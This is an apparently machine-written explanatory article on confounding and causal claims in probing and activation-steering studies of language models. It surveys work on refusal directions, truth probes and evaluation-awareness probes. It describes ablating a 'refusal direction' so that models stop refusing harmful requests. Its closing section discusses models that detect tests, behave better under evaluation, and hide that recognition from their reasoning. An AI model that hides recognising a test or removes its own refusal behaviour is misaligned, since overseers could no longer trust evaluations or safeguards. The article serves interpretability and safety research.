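# Confounding and causal claims in probing and activation-steering studies of neural networks

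## What do probing and steering studies do, and what would make a finding causal?

Probing and activation steering are methods for studying what a neural network computes between its input and its output. In a probing study, researchers train a simple classifier to predict some property of a text, such as whether a statement is true, from the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text. In a steering study, they change the activations as the network runs and see how this affects its output. Researchers now commonly use both methods on large language models to look for internal signs of truthfulness, that a request is harmful, or that the model has recognized it is being evaluated.

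The example texts usually come from existing collections, and texts that differ in the property of interest tend to differ in other ways too, such as length, topic, format or source. Any of these differences could produce the result. Epidemiologists and economists call this problem confounding, and they have developed many methods for dealing with it because they too must often draw causal conclusions without random assignment. How far those methods apply to the inside of a neural network is an open question.

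### Reading and changing activations

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a vector for each token, often several thousand numbers long, called the *activation* at that layer and token position. Many researchers suppose that networks represent concepts as directions in the space of these vectors, so that an activation further along a concept's direction represents that concept more strongly.

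Refusal makes a convenient example. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, and Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction behind this behavior in 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. They took 128 harmful instructions from benchmarks of dangerous requests and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions. They ran each model on both sets, recorded the activations at the tokens just after the instruction, and subtracted one average from the other:

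$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

This *difference of means* can serve as a *probe*. The dot product of $r$ with a new activation gives a score, and a high score suggests that the prompt resembles the harmful set. Studies report how well these scores classify examples not used in training, either as accuracy or as AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect).

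The other standard linear probe is logistic regression, which searches for the weights that best separate the two labels. In *The Geometry of Truth*, a study of true and false statements, Marks and Tegmark (2023) pointed out that these weights can point in a different direction from the difference of means. Suppose a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, and the two directions are not at right angles. Logistic regression tilts its weights away from the truth direction to cancel interference from the second feature. The difference of means recovers the truth direction as long as the second feature varies independently of truth in the data. If the feature is more common among the true statements, the difference of means also includes some of that feature's direction.

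The same vector can also change behavior. *Steering* adds a multiple of it to the activation $x$ while the model runs:

$$x' = x + \alpha r$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. After this change one of the models that Arditi and colleagues tested, Gemma 7B, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, on the ground that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". *Ablation* works in the opposite direction. It measures how far an activation extends along $r$ and subtracts exactly that part, $x' = x - (x \cdot \hat{r})\hat{r}$, where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length one. With that component gone at every layer and token, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions refused far fewer.

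The name "refusal direction" can mislead, because the two sets of prompts differed in harmfulness and source dataset as well as in whether the models refused them, and $r$ averages over all these differences. The link to refusal came from the selection step that followed. Each layer and token position yields a candidate vector, and Arditi and colleagues kept the one that best switched refusal off and on in a separate validation set while otherwise changing the model little.

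*Activation patching* copies a whole activation from one run into another, so it doesn't require a direction. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt ending "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and a second prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago. They stored the activations from the Toronto run, then reran the Chicago prompt many times, each time replacing the activation at one layer and token with its Toronto counterpart, and measured how far the prediction moved from "FALSE" toward "TRUE". The few positions that mattered included the end of the statement and its full stop, where they hypothesized that the model stores whether the statement is true. The equivalent for refusal would be to copy activations from a harmful request into the run on a harmless one and see whether the model refuses.

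### Confounding and randomization

*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* (Igelström, Craig and colleagues, 2022), a glossary for epidemiologists, defines a drug's effect on a patient as the difference between two *potential outcomes*, $Y^{a=1}$ if the patient takes the drug and $Y^{a=0}$ if the patient does not. Nobody can observe this difference, because the patient either takes the drug or does not. Researchers therefore try to estimate the average effect over a group, $E(Y^{a=1} - Y^{a=0})$.

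Comparing people who took a drug with people who did not can get that average wrong. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* retells a small example that the statistician Edward Simpson made up. Half of the treated patients die, and so do half of the untreated, so the drug looks useless. But the death rate is lower with treatment among both men (38 percent against 43) and women (56 percent against 60). The overall rates are equal because women, who die more often either way, make up about two thirds of the treated group and only about two fifths of the untreated one. If sex influenced who got the drug, it is a *confounder*, a common cause of treatment and outcome, and here it hides a benefit of four or five percentage points.

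One remedy is to compare men with men and women with women, then average the two results. This works if sex is the only common cause. With random assignment, we don't have to know what the common causes are. A coin toss is unrelated to a patient's sex, age or income, so these balance out between the groups on average, whether or not anybody recorded them.

The *estimand* is the exact quantity a study tries to learn. In a drug study, it could be the difference between the death rate if every patient in the population took the drug and the rate if none did. The effect among only the patients who took the drug is a different estimand and can have a different value. The question "Does the drug work?" is too vague to be an estimand. An estimand is *identified* if the available data, together with stated assumptions, determine its value. If they don't, a larger sample doesn't help. If nobody had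 recorded sex in Simpson's example, data from a million patients would only show more precisely that half of each group dies.

Identifying a causal effect in a study like this one depends largely on three conditions. *Exchangeability* means that the treated and untreated groups would have had the same average outcome under the same treatment. A randomized trial secures this by design. In an observational study, researchers have to assume it holds after they adjust for the measured confounders, and *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, a guide to causal inference for anthropologists, describes that assumption as inherently untestable from the data. *Positivity* means that every level of the treatment occurs at every level of the confounder. If doctors treated only women, there would be no treated men to compare with the untreated ones. Researchers can check this condition by counting.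 *Consistency* means that the treatment is defined precisely enough that its different versions do not have different effects. A study that lumps together a low and a high dose of a drug estimates some average of the two effects, which may not describe either dose.

### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels by the evidence they need. An *association* question is whether A goes with B. An *intervention* question is whether changing A changes B. A *counterfactual* question is whether B would have been different in a particular past case if A had been different. Evidence from one level does not by itself support a claim at the next. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability research should state its claims in these terms, and they work through refusal as an example.

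At the first level, a researcher collects prompts, notes which ones the model refuses, and tests whether the activations $h$ at some layer predict refusal $y$ (whether $p(y \mid h)$ differs from $p(y)$). If they do, refusal is decodable from that layer. This does not show that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it. The prediction would also succeed if an earlier layer encoded something else that affects both the activations and the refusal.

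At the second level, the researcher sets the activations to a chosen value, written $do(h := \tilde{h})$ in Pearl's notation, lets the rest of the network run as usual, and compares the resulting refusal rate with the rate without the intervention. Steering, ablation and patching all take this form. A change in the rate shows that intervening on these activations affects refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't establish whether the effect would hold for a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training) or whether the researcher has found *the* mechanism of refusal.

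That last doubt has come up in practice. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed eleven refusal directions from prompts that call for a refusal for different reasons. Some prompts ask for dangerous help, some ask for things a text model cannot do, and some leave out information needed for an answer. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between these directions was typically only 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. Yet steering along any of them had nearly the same effect. The unsteered model refused half of the test set, and steering along each direction raised refusal above 90 percent for both harmful and benign prompts. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse, from moral disapproval to terse confusion. A team that had found only one of these directions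 could easily have concluded that no others existed.

The third level concerns one run of the network. For example, after a jailbreak has worked on a particular prompt, a researcher might ask which change to the activations would have made the model refuse that prompt. Extending the answer to other inputs requires further assumptions. Joshi and colleagues hold such claims to a demanding standard, Pearl's three-step procedure: infer from the observed run the background factors that produced it, make the change, and compute the new outcome with those factors held fixed. They argue that patching carries out only the second step.

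This seems too strict for questions purely about activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats a network together with a distribution of inputs as a causal model, with the activations as its variables and the computation graph as its causal graph. The background factors are the prompt and any randomness in sampling the output. A researcher can hold both fixed and run the network again, which a doctor cannot do with a patient. The difficulty returns when the question is about a concept. For example, there is no answer to whether the model would have refused a request if it had recognized the request as harmful until someone specifies which activations count as recognizing harm, and rerunning the network cannot settle that.

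### Decoding a concept, tracking it, and using it

A sentence like "the model represents refusal at layer 14" can mean at least three things, and papers often switch between them without saying so. Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half the claims in a sample of papers could be read as stronger than their evidence supported.

The weakest claim is that refusal is decodable, meaning that some probe predicts it from the activations with good accuracy on new examples. This shows that the activations contain information about refusal, but it does not identify a single direction, because many probes can reach the same accuracy while pointing in different directions.

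A stronger claim is that the probe's score tracks refusal itself and not something that usually accompanies it. Harmfulness is the obvious confounder, because a well-trained model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, and a dataset with only those two cases cannot be used to separate the two concepts. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) added the two missing cases, harmful prompts that models had accepted and harmless prompts that they had refused, and compared their activations with those of the usual cases. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations grouped by harmfulness, with accepted harmful prompts close to refused harmful ones. A few tokens later, at the end of the input, they grouped by refusal, with accepted harmful prompts close to accepted harmless ones. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness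 and refusal directions was only about 0.1.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates could not show that the two do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model whether a given request could cause harm, with "Certainly" as the answer if it could and "No" if it could not. This reverses the usual pattern, in which the model agrees to harmless requests and refuses harmful ones. For a request about making a cake, the model answers "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". If the harmfulness direction only triggered refusals, steering along it would also have left the answer at "No".

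The refusal direction does less well in the same test. Adding it pushes the model toward "No" whatever the request, as one would expect if it simply made refusal-like words more probable. For a request about making a bomb, for example, it changes the answer from "Certainly" to "No". In the discussion under the authors' online summary, also titled *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader objected that "No" is an answer, whereas a model that was really refusing would decline to give one. The authors replied that the direction may well have this shallow effect of eliciting refusal tokens directly. If so, calling it a "refusal" direction overstates what it represents.

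Marks and Tegmark had the same problem with truth, since true statements also tend to be probable text. Negation can reverse this tendency. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is France, which makes the statement false. Truth and text probability correlated at 0.85 in their plain statements about cities and at −0.63 in the negated ones. Probes trained only to separate probable from improbable text did worse than chance on some of the true/false datasets, especially those where the correlation was negative. The probes trained on true and false statements must therefore have been detecting something beyond text probability, although Marks and Tegmark concede that it could be something closely related to truth, such as whether a statement is commonly believed.

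A further claim is that the model *uses* the concept, meaning that its output depends on the information the probe reads. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists mistaking decodability for computation among the basic ways findings in this field go wrong. Joshi and colleagues recount a clear case from BERT, an older language model. A linear probe predicts a word's part of speech from BERT's activations with more than 97 percent accuracy, yet BERT predicted words almost as well after Elazar and colleagues removed the information that such probes exploit.

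Two equally accurate probes can also have very different effects when used for steering. Marks and Tegmark trained two probes for LLaMA-2-13B on the same statements about cities, and both classified statements about the meanings of Spanish words with similar accuracy. They measured the effect of steering on the Spanish statements on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. The logistic regression direction scored 0.13, and the difference-of-means direction scored 0.77.

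An effect on behavior does not establish the second claim either. Marks and Tegmark also computed a difference of means from their probable and improbable texts, which contained no factual statements. The resulting direction classified truth poorly, but it scored 0.70 as a steering vector on the Spanish statements, close to the score of the direction from the city statements. They suggest this may be because truth and text probability correlated at 0.95 in the test statements.

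## How closely does a probing study resemble an observational study?

In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, truth and text probability correlated at 0.95 in one set of statements and at −0.63 in another because of how the statements were chosen. Similarly, in epidemiology, how badly sex confounds a drug study depends on how many men and women are in each group.

A probing study resembles an observational study fairly closely. Each text is a unit, like a patient, and the exposure is the target concept, which a text either has or lacks. The outcome is the activation, although this is a long vector, while a medical outcome is usually a single number. The difference of means compares the average outcome of the exposed texts with that of the unexposed ones. As in an observational study, nobody assigned the exposure at random.

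Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, worked out a close parallel for reward models, networks that score a chatbot's answers and help to train it. Suppose someone wants to know how much such a network rewards positive sentiment, and compares its average score on positive and negative texts. If the negative texts also have more typos, the comparison includes the effect of the typos. It can then show a large effect of sentiment in a network that is completely insensitive to sentiment. The quantity they want is the average treatment effect, the mean difference in score between two versions of a text that differ only in sentiment. Putting the activation $h$ in place of the score gives the corresponding estimand for a probing study:

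$$\tau = E[h(Y(1)) - h(Y(0))]$$

Here $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are versions of the same text with and without the concept.

Not every probe has to estimate $\tau$. Joshi and colleagues classify a probe's estimand as decodability, which is only an association. A classifier that will only sort more texts from the same source can use typos as evidence without harm. Confounding becomes a problem when someone calls the result "the sentiment direction", steers with it, or applies it to texts from other sources.

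### From a text's origin to its activation

A causal graph shows where the typos enter. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) draws one for restaurant reviews. It starts with a state of the world, such as one diner's evening out. The evening shapes the diner's opinions of the food, service, ambiance and noise. These opinions, along with other facts about the diner and the evening, shape the review, which the network then processes.

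In a causal diagram for probing in general, arrows run from a text's origin to its attributes, from the attributes to the text, and from the text to the activation. The target concept $T$ is one attribute and a nuisance attribute $N$ is another, so two routes connect $T$ with the activation. One runs forward through the text and carries the effect of interest. The other runs backward from $T$ to the origin, then forward through $N$ and the text. In the refusal study by Arditi and colleagues, each prompt came from either a benchmark of dangerous requests or Alpaca, and that origin determined both whether the prompt was harmful and how it was phrased. Comparing texts with the same value of $N$ blocks the second route, just as comparing men with men blocks the route through sex.

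### Where the comparison breaks down

A network's weights and input text fully determine its activations. The activations therefore have no hidden causes like the unrecorded genes or habits that can make two patients with identical medical records respond differently to a drug. Where a text came from can affect the activations only through the text's wording.

A probing study can't remove confounding by adjusting for the whole text. Doing so would adjust for every possible confounder at once, but identical texts also have the same value of the concept, which leaves nothing to compare. Researchers therefore have to choose coarser attributes to adjust for, such as length, topic or source. Confounding arises from how such attributes co-occur with the concept across the collection of texts, and cannot arise from anything that happens between the text and the activation.

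The other, more useful difference is that a researcher can write a second version of a text and run the same model on both. Abraham and colleagues had crowdworkers write new versions of 2,299 original reviews, producing a set of 15,089 texts. In their simplified illustration, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter." The difference between the two activations looks like one term of the average in $\tau$, with both potential outcomes observed.

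Nobody can observe the review that the same diner would have written after a terrible lobster. It might have been longer, or left out the decor. Many texts could express the change, and each would produce somewhat different activations. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) showed in *Compared to What?* how much the wording can matter. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9 percent of them. When they only paraphrased one sentence in each question, it changed its answer in 14.1 percent. They argue that every edit is a compound treatment, which combines the attribute with the words that express it. Consistency, in the sense of the previous section, therefore fails. They measured answers, but activations are presumably more exposed to the problem, because a rewording can change an activation without changing the answer.

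Language models can also write the second version, but they make unrequested changes of their own. Reber and colleagues found that a model asked to reverse a text's sentiment nearly always corrected its typos too. They therefore have the model rewrite its own rewrite back to the original sentiment and compare the two rewrites, since both have had their typos corrected. They prove that this gives the right average effect under two assumptions: the unrequested changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of everything else. The second assumption seems strong for an activation deep inside a nonlinear network.

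Even an edit that changes only the intended words can imply other changes. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) used language models as simulated consumers and checked the results against a real experiment with 40 products. Varying the treatment in the prompt systematically shifted variables the prompt had left unspecified. For example, a higher price might suggest a fancier shop. Stating those variables in the prompt can hold them fixed, but it also makes them artificially prominent. Writing new texts therefore removes the correlations in the original collection but may add others.

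### How much of the nuisance enters the direction

A simple model gives the size of the bias. Suppose that the concept and the nuisance attribute are each either present (1) or absent (0), and that each adds its own vector to the activation:

$$h = T a_T + N a_N + \varepsilon$$

The noise $\varepsilon$ averages zero whatever the values of $T$ and $N$. Half the texts have the concept, and the nuisance agrees with it at a rate $\rho$, so that $P(N=1 \mid T=1) = P(N=0 \mid T=0) = \rho$. Among texts with the concept, the average activation is $a_T + \rho a_N$. Among texts without it, the nuisance is present at a rate of $1-\rho$, and the average is $(1-\rho)a_N$. Subtracting one from the other gives

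$$r = a_T + (2\rho - 1)a_N$$

At $\rho = 0.5$ the direction contains none of the nuisance vector. At 0.7 it contains 0.4 of the vector, and at 0.9 it contains 0.8. The size of the dataset does not appear in the formula, so collecting more texts in the same way does not reduce this amount.

The effect on the probe's readings follows from a dot product. Adding the nuisance to a text changes its score by

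$$r \cdot a_N = a_T \cdot a_N + (2\rho-1)\lVert a_N \rVert^2$$

If the two vectors are perpendicular and have length one, then at $\rho = 0.9$ the nuisance raises the score by 0.8 and the concept raises it by 1. A text with only the nuisance therefore scores nearly as high as a text with only the concept. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, simulated this model with 256-dimensional activations. For both logistic regression and the difference of means, the score's sensitivity to the nuisance, as a share of the gap between the two classes, rose from about 0 at $\rho = 0.5$ to about 0.75 at $\rho = 0.9$.

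The first term in the formula, $a_T \cdot a_N$, does not depend on $\rho$. Balanced data yield exactly the right vector, $a_T$, but the score still changes with the nuisance if the network stores the two attributes along overlapping directions. In Klein's simulation with balanced data, greater overlap raised the sensitivity by more than 0.8, while the AUROC of the standard probes changed by at most 0.03. No choice of texts can remove this overlap, because it is a property of the network.

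Klein also gives a two-line example of why accuracy does not reveal any of this. One score equals $T$ and another equals $T + \alpha N$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The second score is at least 1 for every text with the concept and at most $\alpha < 1$ for every text without it. Both scores therefore rank every positive example above every negative one and have an AUROC of 1, but only the second changes when the nuisance changes and the concept stays fixed.

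In a test set drawn from the same collection, $N$ is evidence about $T$, so adding a little of $N$ to a noisy probe score can raise its AUROC. Someone who picks the most accurate of several probes may therefore pick a contaminated one. Klein's experiments on real models, described later, test how closely accuracy and contamination are related.

### Which correlated attributes are confounders?

Whether to adjust for an attribute that covaries with the concept depends on the causal graph. In the short biographies that Klein used, 85 percent of the surgeons are men and 91 percent of the nurses are women. Gender influences which occupation people enter, and it separately affects whether "he" or "she" appears in the text. Because gender is a common cause of the occupation label and the activation, a researcher looking for an occupation direction should compare male surgeons with male nurses and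 female surgeons with female nurses.

A correlation can also come entirely from how a dataset was assembled. In Klein's Amazon reviews, writers refer to themselves about equally often in negative reviews (66 percent) and positive ones (68 percent). As a stress test, Klein resampled the reviews until sentiment and first-person writing agreed 90 percent of the time. The same thing can happen by accident. A curator might keep only reviews that are negative, in the first person, or both. Every positive review in the collection would then be in the first person, while some negative ones would not, so two unrelated attributes would covary. In a causal graph, the decision to keep a review is a *collider*, because arrows from both attributes meet there. Comparing reviews with the same value of the nuisance attribute corrects this too. But filtering texts by something that both attributes affect,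 such as the model's answer, risks creating a correlation that was not there before.

Negation is harder to adjust for. It appears in 64 percent of the negative Amazon reviews and 30 percent of the positive ones, partly because people express negative opinions with phrases like "not good". The reviewer's opinion leads to the word "not", which affects the activation, so negation is on the causal path from sentiment to the activation. Comparing only reviews with the same amount of negation would remove that part of the effect and leave only the effect of sentiment expressed by other means. A researcher may want to know that, but it is a different estimand from the total effect of sentiment, and few people would guess it from the name "sentiment direction".

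Researchers cannot tell from the data alone which case applies, as a brain-imaging study shows. In *Confounds in neuroimaging*, Weber, Teplin and colleagues (2022) predicted the grip strength of healthy young adults from several kinds of brain scan. In 75 people held out for testing, the combined model explained 54 percent of the variance in strength. Men have a much stronger grip on average, so the team subtracted the average for each sex from both the brain features and the strength scores. The model then explained 7.5 percent of the variance, and the team concluded that sex was a clear confound.

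Weber and colleagues then reversed the analysis and predicted sex from the scans. Accuracy was 93 percent, and it fell to 69 percent when they corrected the brain features for strength. The same kind of correction could therefore make strength look like the confound in a study of sex. They also suggest that muscle mass may lie on the path between sex and brain size, with larger brains perhaps supporting larger muscles. If so, correcting for sex also removed some real information about muscle. They propose testing this with an intervention, in which people do strength training to see whether their predicted strength rises.

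As in an observational study, the data from a probing study do not determine which variables to adjust for. For example, whether to adjust for negation depends on what the researcher means by sentiment and on how people come to write the texts, and the researcher cannot learn either from activations alone. Adjustment is also not always possible. Joshi and colleagues point out that if sentiment and topic always change together in a collection of texts, an analysis of those texts cannot recover either one separately.

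### What encoding and decoding models can show

Neuroscientists trained classifiers on brain activity before anyone did so on language models. They distinguish *encoding* models, which predict brain activity from the experimental condition, from *decoding* models, which predict the condition from brain activity. Of the two standard linear probes, a difference of means is an encoding analysis because it describes the average activation for each label, and logistic regression is a decoding analysis because it predicts the label from the activation.

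In *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) found that the causal conclusions a model supports depend on whether it is an encoding or a decoding model, and on whether the condition is a stimulus, which comes before the brain activity, or a response, which comes after it. For a language model, the truth of a statement in the prompt is like a stimulus, and refusal is like a response. In these terms, their rules for a single encoding or decoding model are as follows.

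| | Does the activation vary with the concept? (encoding) | Does the activation improve prediction, given all the others? (decoding) |
|---|---|---|
| Concept in the input, assigned at random | Yes: it is an effect of the concept. No: it is not an effect. | Inconclusive either way |
| Concept in the output | Yes: it is a cause of the output or shares a cause with it. No: it is not a cause. | Inconclusive either way |

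The only firm causal conclusion comes from elimination. If a stimulus and a brain signal vary together, the stimulus affects the signal, the signal affects the stimulus, or something else affects both. Randomizing the stimulus rules out the last two, so the stimulus must affect the signal.

Decoding is inconclusive because a signal can help a decoder without responding to the stimulus. Suppose one electrode picks up the response to a sound plus interference from eye blinks, and a second picks up only the blinks. A good decoder subtracts the second from the first, and so gives weight to an electrode that does not respond to the sound. Marks and Tegmark described this tilt in logistic regression. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, measured it in image classifiers by inserting artificial features, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, so that they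 could compute the true direction. The difference of means matched that direction better than the classifier weights did at every layer they tested, although the weights separated the images better. Their argument assumes that the interfering signals are unrelated to the concept. When the signals covary with the concept, the difference of means has the bias $(2\rho-1)a_N$ derived above.

A decoder can also miss a real effect. If a stimulus changes one brain region, which then changes another, the second region may add nothing to a prediction that already uses the first. Weichwald and colleagues combined both kinds of model to identify such indirect effects. They analyzed brain recordings from 17 people told either to rest or to plan a reaching movement, and separated the activity into six sources. All six varied with the instruction, but only two, in sensorimotor and visual areas, improved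 a decoder that already used the other five. They concluded that the instruction affected the remaining four only indirectly.

That inference probably does not carry over to the layers of a network. It relies on the *faithfulness* assumption that variables are independent only where the causal graph implies it. Suppose one layer computes the next without losing any information. Then each layer can be recovered from the other, and neither improves a decoder that already has the other. The combined rule would label both as indirect effects of the text, although the text reaches the earlier layer first.

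*Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) brought a related problem from neuroscience, called "decoding from the retina", into the debate about probes. A powerful enough decoder can identify from the retina any object it can identify from late visual processing, because the later stages get their information from the retina. Nobody concludes from this that the retina recognizes objects, and for the same reason, decoding whether a statement is true from layer 14 does not show that layer 14 computes whether it is true.

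Most probing studies do not meet the condition for the table's firm "yes", because they do not randomize the concept. In collected texts, a difference in mean activation between true and false statements may arise because the statements' origin affects both their truth and the activation. For refusal, the rules support an even weaker conclusion. An activation that varies with refusal may be one of its causes, or may only share a cause with it, such as the harmfulness of the request. Decoders have the same problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a probe for parts of speech may be detecting how common a word is, because word frequency correlates with part of speech.

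One response is to keep the encoding direction and adjust for the other attributes. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) predicted the activations of text and speech models from many features at once, then removed one set of features at a time and measured how much worse the prediction became. They wanted to separate grammar from vocabulary because many words occur almost exclusively in one grammatical category, so a probe for the category may only be identifying the word. Grammar and vocabulary each contributed independently. This is better evidence than a decoder's accuracy because it measures what grammar adds once vocabulary is accounted for. But Shen and colleagues say that their method is still observational, and it can adjust only for the features that researchers include.

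## What have probes turned out to read instead of the target concept?

Some of the clearest cases concern *evaluation awareness*, which is whether a model detects that it is being tested. If a model behaves better during tests, safety evaluations will be misleading, and its output may not reveal that it detected the test. Researchers have therefore looked for evaluation awareness in the activations, often by training a probe to tell benchmark prompts from ordinary chatbot requests. But benchmark prompts are mostly multiple-choice questions and tidy word problems, which ordinary requests rarely resemble.

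### Tests and prompts formatted like tests

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied context and format separately. Studies usually compare benchmark questions, here from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, with the opening messages of real chatbot conversations, here from ShareGPT. Devbunova added two sets. One contains real requests that look like tests, made by having a language model rewrite ShareGPT messages in benchmark format, for example as a question with four answer options, without mentioning an evaluation. The other contains tests that look like conversation, taken from the first line of each dialogue in MuTual, a benchmark of reasoning about dialogues. Benchmark questions were longer than ShareGPT messages (a median of 248 characters against 113), so Devbunova sampled the messages to match the questions in length. Each set had 1,076 prompts.

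Both probes were logistic regressions on the last token's activation in Llama 3.1 8B. Devbunova trained the usual probe on benchmark questions and ShareGPT messages alone. In those data format and context always agree, which is $\rho = 1$ in the simple model of the previous section. The training set for the second probe contained all four kinds of prompt, so that each format occurred with each context. This is the percentage of prompts that each probe labeled as evaluation at layer 24:

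| Prompts | Usual probe | Probe trained on all four sets |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| First lines of MuTual dialogues | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| ShareGPT messages | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ShareGPT messages in benchmark format | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The usual probe sorted prompts by format. It labeled nearly all the messages rewritten in the benchmark template as evaluation and none of the MuTual lines, and the results at other layers were almost the same. When the messages were rewritten in a formal academic tone without the template, the probe labeled about 0 percent of them as evaluation, so it was responding to layout rather than formality.

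Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the underlying concept, but the evidence for that is much weaker. Its test prompts were a random 20 percent of the same four sets. Both deployment sets come from ShareGPT and both evaluation sets come from benchmarks, so a probe that recognized the topics ShareGPT users ask about could score just as well. The MuTual lines are also a doubtful example of evaluation, as Devbunova partly acknowledges by calling them a proxy. Each is the opening line of a dialogue without the question about it, so a reader would have little reason to suspect a test. The lines are also shorter than the other prompts. The probe scored 100 percent on them, and it seems more likely that it recognized their source than that it recognized a test.

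A fairer check would use benchmarks and conversations from sources absent from training. Devbunova ran both probes on 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, and both probes labeled all of them as deployment. A probe that had learned whether a prompt comes from a test should have labeled some of them as tests, although Llama may not recognize them as such. The finding that the usual probe reads format is well supported for this one model, but whether the second probe reads evaluation context remains open.

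### The wording of the contrast

Wrapping the same task in two different descriptions of the setting also keeps format out of the comparison. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six descriptions of an evaluation and six of ordinary use, then paired every evaluation description with every ordinary-use one around identical task text. This gave 36 difference-of-means directions per model. A model's score was the distance of its AUROC from 0.5 at the best layer, on 400 test items. Researchers have used this score to ask whether larger models are more aware of tests.

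In four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, Noël found that the correlation between probe score and the logarithm of model size depended on how the descriptions were worded. Noël kept one evaluation description, a trial monitored by an oversight team, and changed only the deployment description. The correlation was −0.82 with a deployment description of a private everyday chat, −0.02 with one of a service that an app calls, and +0.94 with one of an agent midway through a job for a user. Of the 36 pairs of descriptions, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. Chaudhary and colleagues had earlier reported that the score rises with size, and Manek had reported the opposite. Both published values fall within the range that Noël produced by rewording.

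A correlation across four models could easily be noise, so Noël split the test items into random halves and computed the trend with model size separately on each. The 36 trends agreed well between halves, with a reliability of 0.87 for the full set, so the ranking of these four models does depend on the wording. Two other model families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2, also gave both positive and negative correlations.

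Noël then divided the variance in the scores among the model, the wording, the test items and their combinations. The model accounted for 0.8 percent. For a comparison between models, the useful quantity is reliability, the share of variance in their measured differences that comes from stable differences between them. With $k$ wordings and $n$ blocks of test items, it is

$$R = \frac{M}{M + \frac{W}{k} + \frac{I}{n} + \frac{U}{kn}}$$

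$M$ is the variance between models, $W$ measures how much the models shift relative to one another when the wording changes, $I$ measures the same shift when the test items change, and $U$ is the remainder. A wording that raises every model's score equally does not affect the comparison, so it does not appear.

Adding test items shrinks only the terms divided by $n$. With a single wording, adding items does not reduce $W$, which in Noël's data is about 47 times $M$. Unlimited items would therefore raise reliability only from 0.018 to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.54. Noël estimates that about nine wordings would raise reliability to the conventional standard of 0.8, on the generous assumption that models differ as much as published scores suggest. These figures are based on four models, and reliability with one wording ranged from 0.01 to 0.26 across the three families.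 But in all three, changing the wording altered the comparison between models more than changing the items did.

This violates consistency, as defined in the first section, because describing a prompt as an evaluation is a treatment with many versions whose effects differ. Two directions built from the same pair of descriptions but different task texts had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions built from different pairs had an average similarity of 0.37.

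Format is also a confound at the testing stage. Noël's 400 items, from a public situational-awareness dataset, contrast synthetic multiple-choice questions with real user requests. A classifier that only counts words separates the two with an AUROC of 0.993. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) probed 35 models on the same set and reached at most 0.86. Noël cautions against ranking word counts above probes, because the word-count classifier was trained on this set's own labels. Still, a probe can score well on these items without any information about evaluation, and Noël found that even directions built to exclude such information achieve much of the performance reported in published work.

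Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a direction from 16 pairs of short prompts such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". They used it to separate user conversations from questions in MASK, an honesty benchmark. In all six models they tested, the AUROC was above 0.7 at the best layer, and random directions did not explain the result. Since the 16 pairs contained no benchmark questions, the direction cannot have picked up benchmark format from them. But the user conversations and MASK questions still differed in format and topic, and a direction that overlaps a little with either difference would separate them better than chance.

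Comparing prompts from the same source avoids that problem but requires knowing which prompts the model took for tests. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognized an evaluation, and not to mention evaluations in its reasoning. They tried to predict the sign from activations, using probes built on the original model. Four directions made from contrasting descriptions, including one made with Heidari and colleagues' method, had median AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56 across four datasets.

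That last recipe did reach 0.93 on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks. All the BBH prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and this first word alone predicted the section sign at 0.97. The best of the ten probes had a median of 0.66. Donnelly and colleagues had trained it on passages of reasoning in which the original model wrote that it recognized a test.

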